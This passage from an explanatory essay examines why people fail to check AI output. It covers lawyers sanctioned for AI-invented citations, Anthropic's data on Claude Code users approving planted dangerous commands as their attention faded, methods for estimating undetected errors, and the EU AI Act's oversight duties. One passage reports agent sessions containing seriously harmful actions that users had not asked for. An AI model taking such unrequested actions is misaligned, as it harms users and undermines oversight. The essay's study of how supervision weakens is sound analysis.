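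Some lawyers have kept submitting false citations after being caught. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in New York in which 14 of the 60 cases in a lawyer's brief didn't exist. The court demanded an explanation, and his reply contained another false citation, as did the next brief he proposed to file. He had put his work through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. The judge entered a default judgment against his client and later ordered him to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

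The lawyer had a very strong motive to check his cases, yet Judge Failla concluded that he either knew they were unsound or had consciously avoided finding out. A court deciding whether a lawyer acted in bad faith asks much the same question as psychologists studying whether people skip a check by choice or by oversight, but the court can question the person under oath.

In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) lists 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in a single brief. When the court asked the lawyer how she had verified her claims, she described no steps, so the court concluded that she had taken none and fined her $2,500. The court had earlier considered requiring lawyers to certify that a human had checked any AI-written text, but it dropped the idea, partly because existing rules already oblige lawyers to be accurate. A certificate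 would have been an easily avoided forcing step, since a lawyer can sign it without opening any of the cited cases.

Liu and colleagues found in court filings that lawyers often blame a lack of time for AI errors. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a Delaware case in which one lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility. The judge found that he and two colleagues had broken the rules of professional conduct, but fined only the other two.

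Professionals can also skip checking an AI tool's answers because they trust its publisher. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found that AI research tools made for lawyers produced false material at rates of 17% to 33%. Of the 117 American lawyer entries for which Vaquill found a named tool, roughly 30 to 40 involved a product sold to lawyers. In the ELM's terms, the publisher's reputation is a cue, and a lawyer who has relied on its printed reports for twenty years has good reason to follow it. But those reports were accurate, and the AI sold under the same name is much less so.

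Checking also takes longer than it first appears. Liu and colleagues note that confirming a case does not exist can take a long time, because the searcher has to rule out a typing error or a gap in the database. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones. Even a real case may not support the claim, and finding out means reading it, which takes far longer than three minutes. Steptoe, a law firm, quotes a federal appeals court as saying that a competent lawyer "must also read and reason" and not merely confirm that a citation is real.

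Still, invented cases are the easiest of these errors to catch, and lawyers keep filing them. Some of these lawyers were short of time, but many seem to have met both conditions. They most likely lacked what Lee and colleagues called awareness, and it may not have occurred to them that a perfectly formatted citation needed checking. This explanation has become harder to believe as the publicity has grown, and it doesn't fit a lawyer whom a judge has already warned.

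### People who supervise AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, and its user may have to approve some of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask permission before it runs a command on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

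Neither number is an overreliance rate. Most commands are harmless, so a careful person would approve nearly all of them, and people reject plans for many reasons, including having changed their minds about what they want. A plan is easier to check in that it is in ordinary language and concerns a decision the user already has views about.

To measure overreliance, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Security researchers found the same habituation with pop-up messages. An automated check blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands. Testers refused only six of the commands it let through, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

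Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with the automated check, and the study suits that purpose. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the automated check refused in the study, so nobody can work out how selective either was.

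The company's figures from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included a seriously harmful action the user had not clearly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. These figures are harder to interpret because people choose which mode to use, and may choose manual approval for riskier work.

A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests, and 62% of users have at some point either used that mode or told the software not to ask again about shell commands.

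Experienced users approve more of an AI agent's work automatically than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic reported that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. The experienced users interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work it does in reply to one message), compared with about 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in, which may be a better use of limited attention. But people who are good at supervising agents may be more likely to keep using them, and an interruption to change direction isn't the same as catching a mistake.

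The testers in Anthropic's study were programmers who knew enough to recognise a clearly dangerous command, but they had little reason to care and had probably stopped reading after dozens of harmless requests. Real users have more reason to care, but they face the same stream of requests, so their attention is limited too.

### Errors that nobody found

Workplace records rarely show how many wrong answers people saw or accepted, because they contain only the errors that someone later found. If a company reverts 12 changes in a thousand, its reviewers may have missed 15 faults or 120.

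This problem is severe for the count of court cases. Charlotin says that his list doesn't track all fake citations, and nobody knows how many lawyers used AI and checked it properly. American lawyer entries could have risen from 14 to 361 because more lawyers use AI, because they check it less, or because more people look for fake citations. More people looking is likely part of the reason, since opposing lawyers now have a financial reason to look. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that had found their fake citations. So the rising count doesn't show that penalties have failed to deter anyone.

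Employers can estimate how many errors they haven't found. Suppose two colleagues separately recheck 500 invoices that Dan approved. The first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, including 10 that the first also found. The second found half of the first colleague's 20, so she probably finds about half of all errors, which puts the total near 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain. This assumes that every error is equally easy to find. In practice, an error that fools one colleague will often fool the other, so the true total is probably higher, and it would be higher still for an AI whose mistakes are convincing.

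Researchers can find the errors that reviewers miss by planting errors, as in the experiments, or by waiting for an event that doesn't depend on the reviewer. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are such an event, so breast screening offers better field evidence than the other settings. By contrast, a badly reasoned contract or a subtle fault in a program may cause no trouble for years, or ever.

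Field data are also weak evidence about causes, because nobody randomly assigned lawyers more time or reviewers fewer pull requests. The judgments here about which condition was missing are interpretations, and another explanation would often fit the evidence.

### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses this problem for high-risk AI systems, which include ones that mark students' work, score people's creditworthiness or form part of many medical devices. Companies that supply such systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. The systems must also enable those people to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

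These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026 and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. An AI that helps read mammograms would normally belong to the later group. Ordinary coding assistants and lawyers' research chatbots generally fall outside Article 14, although the Act's list includes AI that helps judges research and interpret the law.

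Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly concerns a reviewer's ability to check a system. It requires that she have information about the system, output she can interpret and a way to reject that output. Article 26 adds that organisations using a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support might include enough time for checking, but the Act sets no minimum.

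It does much less to motivate people to check. Awareness of automation bias may help someone who would not have thought to question the AI, but the clinicians in the chest X-ray experiment knew that their system was unreliable and followed its wrong advice anyway. Under the strictest rule, which covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must, with some exceptions, separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, the rules would apparently let a hospital train its radiologists and give them full authority to overrule the AI, but schedule so many scans that they have only seconds for each.
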